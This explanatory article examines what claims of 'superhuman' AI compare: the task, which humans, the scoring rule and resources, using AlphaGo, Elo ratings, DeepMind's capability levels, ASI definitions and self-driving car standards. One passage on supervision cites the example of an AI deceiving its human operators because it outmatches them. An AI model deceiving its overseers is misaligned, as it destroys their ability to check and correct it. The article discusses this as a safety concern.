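# What "superhuman" AI means: which human it must beat, and whether efficiency counts

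## What a claim of superhuman performance compares

Researchers and journalists call an artificial intelligence (AI) system superhuman when it does some task better than people do. They apply the word both to chess programs that no living player can beat and to systems that have only outscored the average person, or the average professional, on a test. People also disagree about whether a system counts as superhuman if it needed far more electricity, money or practice than a person needs for the same result.

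Both disagreements came up over AlphaGo, a program that Google's London company DeepMind built to play Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee was among the top three players in the world, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, and before AlphaGo no program had beaten a professional under regular tournament conditions.

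AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but he was only one player, and he won a game against it. Whether AlphaGo counts as superhuman depends on whether a program must be able to beat all of the world's top three players or just one of them. It may also depend on whether efficiency counts, since AlphaGo had learned from more games than anyone could play in a lifetime and ran on dozens of processors.

A claim that a system is superhuman has four parts: a task, a group of humans, a rule for what counts as doing better, and a set of conditions, including the resources each side may use. People who make such claims seldom state all four. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul, the task was Go on the full board, the group was Lee alone, and the rule was the most wins in five games. The conditions included a clock for both sides but no limit on the resources the program could use to learn the game. Changing any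 of the four parts may change whether the same program counts as superhuman.

### One task or nearly all of them

"Chess" sounds like one task, but a chess program faces a different problem in every game and with every opponent. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, handles this by treating a task as a set of instances, each with some probability of turning up. An instance might be one maze out of all possible mazes, or one game against one opponent. The system's performance on an instance is the result it would get on average over many attempts, since many systems do not act the same way twice. Its performance on the whole task is then the average over instances, with the common ones counting for more. For a finite set of instances:

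Ψ = p₁ψ₁ + p₂ψ₂ + … + pₙψₙ

Here ψ₁ is the performance on the first instance, p₁ is the probability that the first instance turns up, and so on.

The probabilities strongly affect the result. Imagine a chess program that scores 60% against grandmasters and 40% against a few amateurs who have discovered a trap it always falls into. It looks stronger than the grandmasters if it is tested only against them, but it scores 50% if half its games are against those amateurs. Burden raises a similar case about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and asks whether it would be good at chess if it could defeat a champion and then lose to an amateur.

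The name of the task can also suggest a broader ability than the test measured. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 did well on the American bar exam, and Burden is willing to call it superhuman at exams of this kind, "whatever that is worth". But he denies that the scores show it could practise law as well as a human. In people, exam results correlate with other legal abilities, but nobody had shown that this was true of a language model.

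Calling a system superintelligent claims much more than calling it superhuman at one board game, as AlphaGo may have been. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". He didn't specify which humans he meant. Guy Zidkia, the head of a company called mylo AI, was more specific when he spoke to Giella (2026) for *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. He said the system must surpass "the best human minds".

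The US government now uses a similar term, "Super Intelligence", for AI systems regardless of how well they perform. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term covers whatever US law already defined as AI, as Giella reports, so it includes programs that recommend films.

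### Which humans

Burden calls "super-human performance" a vague term that could mean performing better than the average person at the task, the average expert, any human, or the collective ability of humanity. He is mostly concerned with the last, because he wants to know how anyone could check a machine's answers once no human can produce or verify them. Checking is easy in Go, where the rules settle who won, but harder with mammograms, where someone with expertise has to help establish the right answers before anyone can score the machine.

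The same score can count as superhuman on some of these readings and not on others. Suppose ten members of a chess club each try the same 100 puzzles and solve 10, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18, 20, 22, 34 and 90 of them. The mean is 250/10 = 25, the median is 17 (halfway between the two middle scores, 16 and 18), and the maximum is 90. The strongest player raises the mean so much that eight of the ten players score below it.

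A program that solves 21 puzzles beats the median but not the mean, so whether it is "better than average" depends on which average is meant. A percentile avoids this ambiguity because it gives the share of the group that a score exceeds. With 21 puzzles, the program beats seven players out of ten, which puts it at the 70th percentile. With 40 it would be at the 90th, but would still have solved fewer than half as many puzzles as the club's best player. Percentiles allow finer grades than "average" and "best", and researchers at Google DeepMind later based a scale of AI performance on them.

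Humanity as a whole is harder to beat than the best human, and the same is true in this small club. The strongest member solved 90 of the 100 puzzles. If the other nine members solved six of the remaining ten, the club as a whole solved 96, and a program would need to solve 97 to beat it. That total only combines what the members solved separately, and they might have solved more if they had been allowed to talk.

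If we add ten people who don't know how the pieces move and solve nothing, the mean drops to 12.5 and the median to 5, while the maximum stays at 90. A program that solves 15 puzzles is below average in the club but above average among all twenty people. For a skill that few people have, the gap between "better than the average expert" and "better than the average person" can be very large.

The maximum has the advantage of not changing when beginners join, but somebody has to find the best player and get them to take the test. If the club's strongest member had stayed at home, a program that scored 40 would have beaten everyone tested.

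A claim of superhuman performance needs to specify which version of a system it is about, as well as which humans it is compared with. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. Fan was a professional, but Scientific American put him outside the world's top 300 and added that even a lifetime of training would not enable him to beat somebody like Lee Sedol. Lee looked at the five published games and predicted that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0, or 4–1 on a bad day. That was a reasonable inference about the version that had played Fan, but the version Lee faced in Seoul was much stronger.

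### What counts as better

Most tests compare average results, such as the share of games won or of questions answered correctly. Judging by margin of victory instead would underrate AlphaGo, because DeepMind designed it to maximise the probability of winning and ignore the size of the win. In Scientific American's example, it would choose a 90% chance of winning by two stones over an 85% chance of winning by fifty, which few human players would do.

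Reliability is another possible rule. Two systems can have the same average even if one is a little worse than an expert everywhere and the other is excellent except for occasional blunders that no expert would make. Which is preferable depends on the consequence of a blunder, which in a game is losing the game.

Chess players measure strength by average results, adjusted for the strength of the opponent. An Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, is a number from which one can compute the expected score between two players, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then A's expected score per game is:

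E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb - Ra)/400))

If A is rated 2000 and B is rated 1800, the exponent is -200/400 = -0.5, and 10^(-0.5) is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or about 0.76. A should score about 76 points in 100 games. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so a player rated 2800 should do equally well against one rated 2600. After a game, a player's rating rises if the result was better than E and falls if it was worse.

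The formula can also estimate a difference in strength from results. AlphaGo won four of its five games, a score of 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of about 240 points. But five games is a very small sample. If two players were equal and each game were a coin toss, a given player would still win at least four of the five about 19% of the time (6 of the 32 possible sequences). On its own, the Seoul match proved that AlphaGo could beat Lee, but it was weaker evidence that AlphaGo was the better player.

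The evidence for Deep Blue was even weaker. Kasparov won their first match 4–2 in 1996 and lost the second 2½–3½ in 1997, so he scored 6½ points to the machine's 5½ over all twelve games. IBM had improved the machine between the matches, which is a good reason not to combine the scores. But then the claim about the 1997 machine rests on six games and a one-point lead.

A high Elo rating also doesn't guarantee reliability. The formula treats strength as a single number, so it predicts that a program rated above the world champion will almost never lose to an amateur. If one amateur has found a way to beat the program every time, those losses will barely lower its rating as long as the two seldom play.

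### What each side may use

The remaining part of the claim is the conditions of the comparison. Some are familiar from human competition, such as how long each side may think and whether it may consult books. Lee's preparation was also a condition, since the only AlphaGo games he could study were by an older, weaker version.

Resources are harder to compare, because a machine uses them both to learn a skill in training and to apply it afterward, for instance when choosing moves in a match. AlphaGo's training began with 30 million board positions from 160,000 recorded human games. A neural network (a program that learns by adjusting many numerical connections) learned from these positions to predict the move a strong player would choose. The program then played millions of games against itself, and DeepMind used 30 million positions from self-play to train a second network to estimate how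 likely a position was to lead to a win. During a match, the first network proposed moves and the second evaluated them, while the program searched through possible continuations.

Training happens once, and its cost is spread over everything the system does afterwards. A hypothetical system that costs $10 million to train and $1 a game to run would cost an average of $10,001 a game over its first thousand games, but $2 a game over ten million. A professional who charges $500 a game is much cheaper than the system over a thousand games and much more expensive over ten million, and both calculations are correct. People also need training, which takes years of study and teachers' time. A critic who compares a machine's training with only the few hours a human spent at the board leaves out most of what went into the human's performance.

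The comparison also depends on which resource one counts, because energy, money, time and experience can each favour a different side. AlphaGo learned slowly per game. The first stage of its training alone used 160,000 games, which would take someone playing ten a day almost 44 years to get through. But it improved quickly in calendar time. Within about half a year it went from beating Fan to beating Lee, an improvement that, according to Scientific American, Fan himself could not make in a lifetime.

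Money is the least stable of the four because prices change. A system that costs more than a human expert this year may cost less next year with no change in how it works, while the number of games it learned from stays the same. Energy is in between, because the electricity used in training is fixed but the electricity used per game falls when the same program runs on more efficient chips.

A program's performance can also depend on the computing it uses when it runs. It will often play better if it searches longer or on more processors, so its score applies to a particular amount of computing. Spreading AlphaGo over a network of some 1,200 processors improved its play only marginally, according to Scientific American, which gave most of the credit to self-play. Other systems gain far more from extra computing when they run, and their scores can be very misleading if the amount isn't reported.

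## The case for requiring victory over the best human

Under the best-human standard, a system is superhuman at a task only if it outperforms every human at it, not just the average person or even nearly everyone.

The rule goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In *Superintelligent* (2016), an article for the online encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky takes Good's term to mean what others now call superintelligence. Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence left open which humans the machine must exceed, but a survey he ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in the early 2010s asked AI experts about machines that greatly surpass "every human in most professions". According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reprints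 the results, the median expert gave a 10% chance that such machines would exist within two years of the first machines to match a typical human in most professions, and a 75% chance that they would exist within thirty.

People also follow this rule when they tell the history of game programs. In 1992, IBM's backgammon program TD-Gammon became better than the average human player but could not beat the best players. *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) calls it a strong program and reserves "superhuman" for its successors of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

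### Five levels of performance

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, put the best-human standard at the top of a scale they designed at Google DeepMind. They wanted a way to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. The scale applies both to general systems and to narrow ones that do a single task:

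| Level | Name | Minimum performance | Game programs at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | |
| 2 | Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | |
| 3 | Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | |
| 4 | Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5 | Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaZero, Stockfish |

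Skilled adults are adults who have the skill in question, so a system that writes English, for example, is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues originally called Level 4 "Virtuoso". They now call it "Exceptional", a name they took from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), because they think it describes the level better.

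The step from level 4 to level 5 covers only the last percentile, but that percentile can contain a lot of people. If ten million people play a game competently, level 4 includes both a system exactly at the 99th percentile, which is weaker than 100,000 of them, and a system that can beat all but three.

Morris and colleagues say their placement of example systems is approximate, and they don't explain why they put AlphaGo below AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. One possible reason is that Deep Blue and AlphaGo each beat one great player in a short match, without winning every game, whereas no human can compete with Stockfish, a free chess program.

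This explanation works for the AlphaGo of 2016 but less well for later versions. The AlphaGo entry in the scale also cites a 2017 paper about a version that learned Go without using any human games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* lists AlphaGo's May 2017 win over the top-ranked player Ke Jie under "superhuman level". IBM applies an even looser standard and includes both Deep Blue and AlphaGo among the systems that "ostensibly outperform all humans" at their task. So people who agree on the rule can still disagree about which programs satisfy it, because they demand different amounts of evidence.

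### Weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman and "efficient"

Yudkowsky uses a scale that distinguishes beating the best humans narrowly from beating them by a wide margin. A system is infrahuman if it does worse than most humans, and par-human if it does about as well as most. It is weakly superhuman if it is "better than all the humans most of the time" and better than most humans every time. It is strongly superhuman if it is better than all humans by a significant margin, and optimal if nothing could do better.

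A Go program that scores 60% against the world champion is weakly superhuman, with an Elo rating about 70 points above the champion's. If it scored 99%, the gap would be about 800 points, and it would be hard to deny that the program was strongly superhuman. Yudkowsky doesn't say how large a margin has to be to count as significant.

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee 4–1 would probably be weakly superhuman on this scale, if it could have done as well against the other top players, but it is not superhuman on the scale of Morris and colleagues.

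The optimal category covers games that people can already play perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, a perfect program can only draw against a competent adult, so it can't outperform every human. Checkers is also a draw if both sides play perfectly, as researchers proved in 2007. If a superintelligence had to outperform every human in every domain, tic-tac-toe alone would make one impossible. Yudkowsky therefore defines a superintelligence as a system that is either strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain.

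Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* also calls a system "efficient" relative to you if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance. This sense of the word has nothing to do with energy, money or practice. For example, even a superintelligence couldn't know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you shouldn't be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high. The system could use the same reasoning you did, and would already have corrected its estimate. Stock prices are the closest familiar case. They are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict whether they will prove too high or too low over the next month.

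Efficiency can also apply to choices of action. If a good chess program makes a move that looks like a blunder to an ordinary player, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks. A grandmaster with hours to study the position doesn't have to defer as much. At the time of the Arbital article, chess programs were far stronger than any human but still made some moves that a human could correctly identify as mistakes, so they were efficient relative to most people but not relative to humanity.

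A system can meet the best-human standard without being efficient, because the standard is about overall results. A system is efficient only if there is no situation in which people can see it making a mistake.

### Beating whole organisations

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proposed a much higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI). In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call AlphaGo superhuman in a single domain, but they require an ASI to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. They chose groups partly because one AI system may run as millions of copies at once, which makes it hard to say whether to count it as an individual or a crowd.

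They compare an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. Such a group is about the size of a research field or a large corporation. The ASI must reliably do better than the group and finish perhaps ten times faster or more. With 20,000 experts, the group would put in 200,000 person-years of work, and the ASI would have to produce a better result within a year.

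Genewein and colleagues fix the date of the technology the human experts can use because human ability keeps rising as tools and education improve. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI to do it for them, so no system could outperform them. Experts with the technology of 2010 could not build an ASI in ten years, so the comparison stays meaningful.

The same problem arises with a single human. A chess player who can consult Stockfish plays as well as Stockfish, so Stockfish is superhuman only if its opponents have to play without it. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people being compared should have tools, and suggest that it may depend on the task. They would prefer to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since the car would replace that kind of driver.

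Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition that needs no date, under which a system would be an ASI if it performed as well alone as it did with a large group of humans. They rejected this "human obsolescence" definition because it might set the bar much higher, since people could keep improving their own abilities with AI for a long time. The definition also makes it easy to overlook that somebody still has to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

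Nobody can run the comparison with the experts of 2010. At best, an evaluator could look at what a field of that size achieved in a decade and judge whether the system would have achieved more. Genewein and colleagues describe their terms as informal, which is probably good enough for discussing how AI might develop after AGI, but would not settle a dispute over whether a particular system qualified.

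### Why draw the line at the best human

One argument is that the word "superhuman" suggests something beyond what humans can do. If beating the median were enough, about half of all people would be superhuman at any given task, and even a 99th-percentile threshold would include one person in a hundred. No human can qualify under the best-human standard, because the best human would have to outperform himself.

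That is a good reason not to use the word for merely above-average performance without saying so, but it doesn't settle whether the system must beat individuals or groups. Genewein and colleagues start from much the same reading of "super", as above and beyond human intelligence, and set a bar far above any individual human.

Another argument is that the best human gives a fixed point of comparison. The beginners who joined the chess club in the previous section lowered the average score but not the highest. Researchers who test a system against "the average person" can change the result by recruiting students instead of retired people, or professionals instead of volunteers. They have less freedom if the system must beat everyone. In chess and Go, players have competed in public for generations, so it is fairly clear who the best are.

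A more practical argument is that the best-human standard marks the point at which people can no longer beat the system or check its work. If a million adults have some skill and a system performs at the 99th percentile, about 10,000 people are still better than it and can look for its mistakes. Once the system outperforms everyone, nobody's judgement is more reliable than the system's.

However, supervision usually gets difficult well before that point. Shah and colleagues write that a system becomes harder to oversee as the gap between it and its overseer widens, and the overseer is rarely the best person in the world. Their safety plan prepares for systems at level 4, and they intend to use AI to help supervise them because they don't expect humans to manage alone. Morris and colleagues expect many of the most extreme risks to appear at level 4 as well as level 5. Their example is an AI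 that deceives its human operators because it is more capable than they are, though it need not be more capable than everyone.

A commenter on Arbital similarly objected to treating efficiency as the important threshold. The commenter argued that neither the safety problem nor a system's economic value changes in kind when the system becomes smarter than people in every way. Another contributor replied that efficiency is still useful to reason with. If someone claims that a very capable AI would pursue its goal in some clumsy way, and a human can think of a better way in five minutes, the claim is probably wrong.

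Checking can also be much easier than doing. A player who would never have found a forced checkmate can often confirm it once someone points it out. For tasks like that, people can supervise a system that outperforms all of them. The best-human standard therefore tests whether a system outperforms everyone, but not whether people can still check its work.

### The highest score depends on how many people have tried

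In practice, the best human isn't such a fixed point. The more people researchers test, the higher the best score tends to be, even if the population stays the same. Let F(x) be the share of the population that scores x or less. If n people take the test independently, the probability that none of them scores above x is:

P(highest score ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ

The highest score is equally likely to fall above or below the value of x that makes this probability one half. Imagine a test whose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10:

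| People tested | Typical highest score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 65 |
| 100 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 88 |
| 1,000,000 | 98 |

A system that scores 80 will usually beat the best of a hundred people but lose to the best of ten thousand. The mean stays close to 50 in all four cases, and the 99th percentile of the population is about 73 however many people take the test. If a company reports that its system outscored every one of a few dozen people, that is only weak evidence that no human can beat it.

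The uncertainty is also hard to estimate. Statisticians often estimate how much an average might vary by repeatedly drawing samples from the people they have already tested. This doesn't work well for a maximum, because no such sample can contain a score higher than the highest already recorded.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, when they designed a way to compare AI systems with people on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention. They propose testing a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and reporting the percentage that the system outperforms. They acknowledge that beating the highest score in the sample would be a somewhat stronger test than reaching the 99th percentile, but point out that "it is difficult to quantify the uncertainty around a maximum value". They think even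 a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because any practical sample will miss part of the range of human ability. Morris, Dafoe and Legg, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier helped to define "superhuman" as outperforming 100% of humans, but they relied on percentiles for measurement.

One possible reply is to require a statistical margin. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, requires a superintelligence to outperform groups of experts by more than chance could easily explain. For each kind of task, the margin is:

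m = d/(s/√n)

Here d is the average difference between the system's scores and the experts' scores, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and n is the number of tasks. Chojecki suggests that m should be at least 2. If a system leads by 3 points on average over 100 tasks, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10, then m = 3/(10/10) = 3 and the system passes. With only 25 tasks, the same lead and standard deviation give m = 3/(10/5) = 1.5, and the system fails.

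This guards against a lucky choice of tasks, but not against the absence of the best expert. The formula accounts only for the experts who were tested, so adding more tasks cannot show whether a better expert was left out.

A large lead protects better. In the example above, increasing the group from ten thousand people to a million raises the typical highest score by only 10 points. A system that scores 120 would beat the typical best scorer in either group, while one that scores 90 would beat only the smaller group's. The instability of the maximum is therefore a serious problem for a system near the top of the human range, but a minor one for a system far above it, as Yudkowsky requires strongly superhuman systems to be. Chess programs are now so far ahead of every human that it hardly matters whether some unknown player is slightly better than the world champion.

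But a program that outperforms everyone who took a test may still lose to an exceptional person. Suppose a program is far better at some kind of mental arithmetic than everyone except one savant, who is better than the program. Under the best-human standard, the program isn't superhuman while the savant is alive, but it becomes superhuman when the savant dies, even though the program hasn't changed.

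Defenders of the standard can accept this result. As long as the savant is alive, a human can do better than the program, and its developers can still say that it beats all active competitors. It would be at level 4 on the scale of Morris and colleagues, which accurately describes a program that outperforms nearly everyone. Developers can also name the group and the date, for example "every player in the 2026 world rankings". That claim is narrower, but the savant doesn't disprove it.

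### Tasks with no best human

The standard also assumes that someone can rank people at the task. Under Ismail's definition, one player outperforms another by having the higher expected payoff over repeated contests in which the two swap roles, so that neither benefits from moving first. In chess, twenty pairs of games may be enough to identify the better player, but backgammon needs more because of the dice.

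He adds that it is not always clear what "superhuman" would mean when one player's gain isn't the other's loss. His example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to stop or continue. The total payoff grows each time somebody continues, but whoever stops gets the larger share. The standard game theory argument works backwards from the end. The last player should stop, so the player before should stop first, and so on, which means the first player should stop immediately. In experiments with long versions of the game, people overwhelmingly continue at first, and they earn considerably more than they would by stopping.

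A program that played the theoretical solution would therefore earn less than an average person when paired with people, though stopping at once would be right against a player who always did the same. How well a strategy does depends on who else is playing, so there may be no single best human for a program to beat. For this reason, Ismail's definition of a superhuman AGI includes a requirement that experts not judge its play below average in any game, which he admits makes the definition partly subjective.

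The standard is very easy to meet on tasks that people can't do at all. Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might communicate with animals or decode thoughts from brain signals, and note that it would then outperform all humans by definition. A pocket calculator also outperforms everyone at long division, but Morris and colleagues put calculator software at level 0 because they don't count it as AI.

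*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using human performance as the yardstick. Programs that improve by playing against themselves can surpass people without imitating them, and a benchmark tied to human scores may limit testing to tasks people happen to do. The paper recommends measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks instead. But its definition requires the system to be able to "exceed humans at any task humans can do", so anyone applying it still has to decide which humans the system must exceed.

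## The case for counting victory over the average human

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, uses "superhuman" for AI that is "better than most humans, or even most experts". He wrote this in *Superhuman?*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, when GPT-4 was among the strongest public models. By his definition, AI was already superhuman at some surprisingly complex jobs. One of his examples is helping someone see a distressing situation in a better light, which GPT-4 did better than 85% of humans. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, the 85th percentile of skilled adults is only level 2, "Competent".

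Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's Chief Futurist, used the word in much the same way in July 2026, when he said that frontier AI is superhuman because it is smarter than almost everyone. His claim is broader than Mollick's because it concerns being smart in general, not doing one job. In an August interview, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), he suggested that society may already have entered an age of AGI without fully recognising it, because most people have got used to abilities that would have seemed unimaginable a few years earlier.

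Under both usages, some people can still be better than the machine. The argument for calling it "superhuman" anyway is that those people seldom matter to someone deciding whether to use an AI system. For example, few people with a legal problem can hire the best lawyer in the country.

### The help people can actually get

Mollick had made the practical argument in 2023, in *The Best Available Human Standard*. He proposed asking whether the best AI available at a particular time and place would solve a problem better than the best human actually able to help. His main example is a would-be entrepreneur. About a third of Americans had had an idea for a startup in the previous five years, but few had acted on it. An experienced cofounder would help more than an AI, but is hard to find. In twenty minutes, Mollick got GPT-4 to suggest business ideas, build a working mock-up of a website for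 one of them, and criticise the result in the role of a schoolteacher. The shortage of experts is worse in education, health care and mental health, and he writes that many people have nobody available to help them.

Mollick's standard can give a different result from the typical-human standard. A patient at a leading hospital may have a far better doctor than average, while someone in a remote village may have no doctor at all, so the same system could fail his standard at the hospital and pass it in the village. It could also fail in the village, because bad medical advice can be worse than none. Mollick had only "hints and intuitions" that AI met his standard in entrepreneurship and coaching, and he thought the systems of 2023 could not yet handle education, health care or mental health well or safely.

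*Superhuman?* ties the idea more closely to the average practitioner. It describes a tier of AI that beats the average expert at one clearly defined, difficult task. According to the paper, you would rather consult such an AI than a random expert, although the best humans would still be better.

If a system outperforms 70% of experts, it has a 70% chance of being better than one expert picked at random. If you can consult several experts and tell which is best, the system has about a 34% chance (0.7³) of beating the best of three and about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of beating the best of five. The average practitioner is therefore a sensible comparison for a person who gets whichever expert is on duty, but an organisation that can choose from hundreds of applicants should compare the system with someone near the top of the profession.

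### Average over which people

Mollick's phrase "most humans, or even most experts" covers two different groups. He reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, non-specialists score about 35% and experts score about 90% in their own fields. Meta's largest Llama 3 model scored as high as 86%, far above the non-specialists and a little below the experts. But nobody is an expert in every subject on the test, so a person who took all of it would probably score well below 86%. The model may therefore have been worse than the average expert in each field but better than any individual human on the whole test.

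The bar exam gives a similar result with a narrower gap. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile. A later analysis that Mollick describes put it at about the 69th percentile of everyone who took the exam and the 48th percentile of those who passed. By that analysis, GPT-4 did better than the average candidate but slightly worse than the average candidate who passed.

Definitions of AGI also use different averages. Thompson, in *Alan's ASI checklist (first 50)*, sets AGI at the level of the median human and superintelligence at the level of an expert in practically any field. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for superintelligence, which must beat tens of thousands of experts working together.

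*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a "well-educated adult" as the standard. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and general knowledge, and gives each one 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Because no ability can contribute more than 10%, a system that knows far more than any educated adult gets no extra credit for it. Hendrycks and colleagues say their target is not a "superhuman aggregate" of what all well-educated people know and can do.

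Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. This is a compromise between covering the full range of human ability and learning how a system will cope with real situations, which often require knowledge people acquire at school. Excluding adults with less education will probably raise the median on many tests. Burnell and colleagues think a system that scores above the median on all ten of their faculties would probably perform well in many real-world settings, while one that falls below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle in some of them.

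These researchers use the average to define human-level AI, and someone could use that definition to argue for the typical-human standard. If matching the average person makes a system human-level, then beating the average person should make it more than human-level, which is roughly what "superhuman" means. But this argument treats human level as a single point, when human performance covers a range that a system has to exceed before it is more than human.

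An evaluation can also compare a system with just one practitioner. *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI* (Saralajew, Shaker and colleagues, 2022) describes a blind test in which a lead expert sends out tasks, and each is randomly assigned to either another expert or the AI system. The lead expert accepts or rejects every solution according to fixed guidelines, without knowing that an AI is involved. If the lead expert accepts the system's solutions much more often than the other expert's, Saralajew and colleagues say the system "exhibits superhuman abilities".

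Suppose the lead expert accepts 90 of the system's 100 solutions and 70 of the human's 100. The system would probably count as superhuman, although the framework doesn't specify how large the gap must be. If a more careful colleague had taken the human's place and got 92 accepted, the same system would not count as superhuman. The framework allows a group of experts to replace the single human, which would make the result depend less on who took part.

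The blind design is still useful, because the lead expert can't mark a solution down for coming from a machine. The lead expert also only has to be able to judge the solutions, not solve the tasks. But in one version of the test, the human expert's answers serve as the answer key, so the human scores 100% by definition and no system can score higher.

### Which driver a self-driving car must beat

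In Britain, the choice of human to compare against will determine which self-driving cars may use the roads. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) requires the Secretary of State for Transport to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and at making Britain's roads safer through their use. The Secretary of State can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until the statement takes effect. The government consulted on a draft until 9 September 2026 and, according to BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers, plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027.

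Two law reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, had earlier considered three possible safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), everyone who responded to their consultation agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but respondents disagreed beyond that.

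The department favours the careful and competent driver as the standard, and considers this higher than the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired. A few dangerous drivers can raise the average crash rate a lot. Suppose 90 out of 100 drivers have 1 crash per million miles, and the other 10 have 21. If they all drive the same distance, the average is (90 × 1 + 10 × 21)/100 = 3. A self-driving car with 2 crashes per million miles would crash a third less often than the average, but twice as often as 90 of the 100 drivers. The roads would be safer if the car replaced drivers at random, but more dangerous if only the careful drivers bought it.

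The car in this example could meet the Act's second aim while failing the first. Some respondents to the government's 2025 call for evidence thought that even "careful and competent" was too low a standard for machines that never get tired. The department replied that nobody has defined a higher standard or knows how to measure one, and that asking for more than the planned United Nations regulation does would delay the benefits. In its public workshops, people accepted the "careful and competent" standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's.

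But the careful and competent driver is hard to define exactly. In *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, the department describes the phrase as the legal benchmark for judging human drivers. It proposes testing vehicles on behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, instead of setting a maximum crash rate. For systems that keep a car in its lane, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining the driver more specifically, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

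The largest set of results comes from Waymo, an American company that runs taxis without drivers, and its main comparison is with the average. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The table gives approximate counts, worked out from the company's published percentages and differences:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Average human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
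|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Three is a small number, but chance alone can't explain the difference. If serious crashes happen independently at a steady rate, a count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average of up to about 9 over the same distance, which would still be a reduction of roughly 85%.

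Waymo compares its cars with a local human average. It takes police-reported crash rates from the areas where it operates, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The human rate of serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco but only 0.10 in Phoenix, so a car with a rate of 0.2 would be better than the average human in San Francisco but not in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate is 0.02 or less in every city listed. However, Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the results may not apply to country lanes, because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

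Waymo says it compares its cars with all drivers because it wants to know how its technology changes the status quo. It can't calculate a crash rate for unimpaired, attentive drivers, since nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Based on the published figures, such a driver would have to have about one nineteenth as many serious crashes as the average driver, and between a fifth and a sixth as many injury crashes, to match Waymo. It is unknown whether such drivers are that much safer.

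Waymo built a model of a driver who is never distracted, sleepy or drunk. The company calls it NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict", and acknowledges that no such driver exists. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) explains how the model calculates the driver's response time. It is measured from the moment something violates the driver's expectations, and it is shorter if the danger appears suddenly, as when the car in front brakes hard, than if it builds up slowly.

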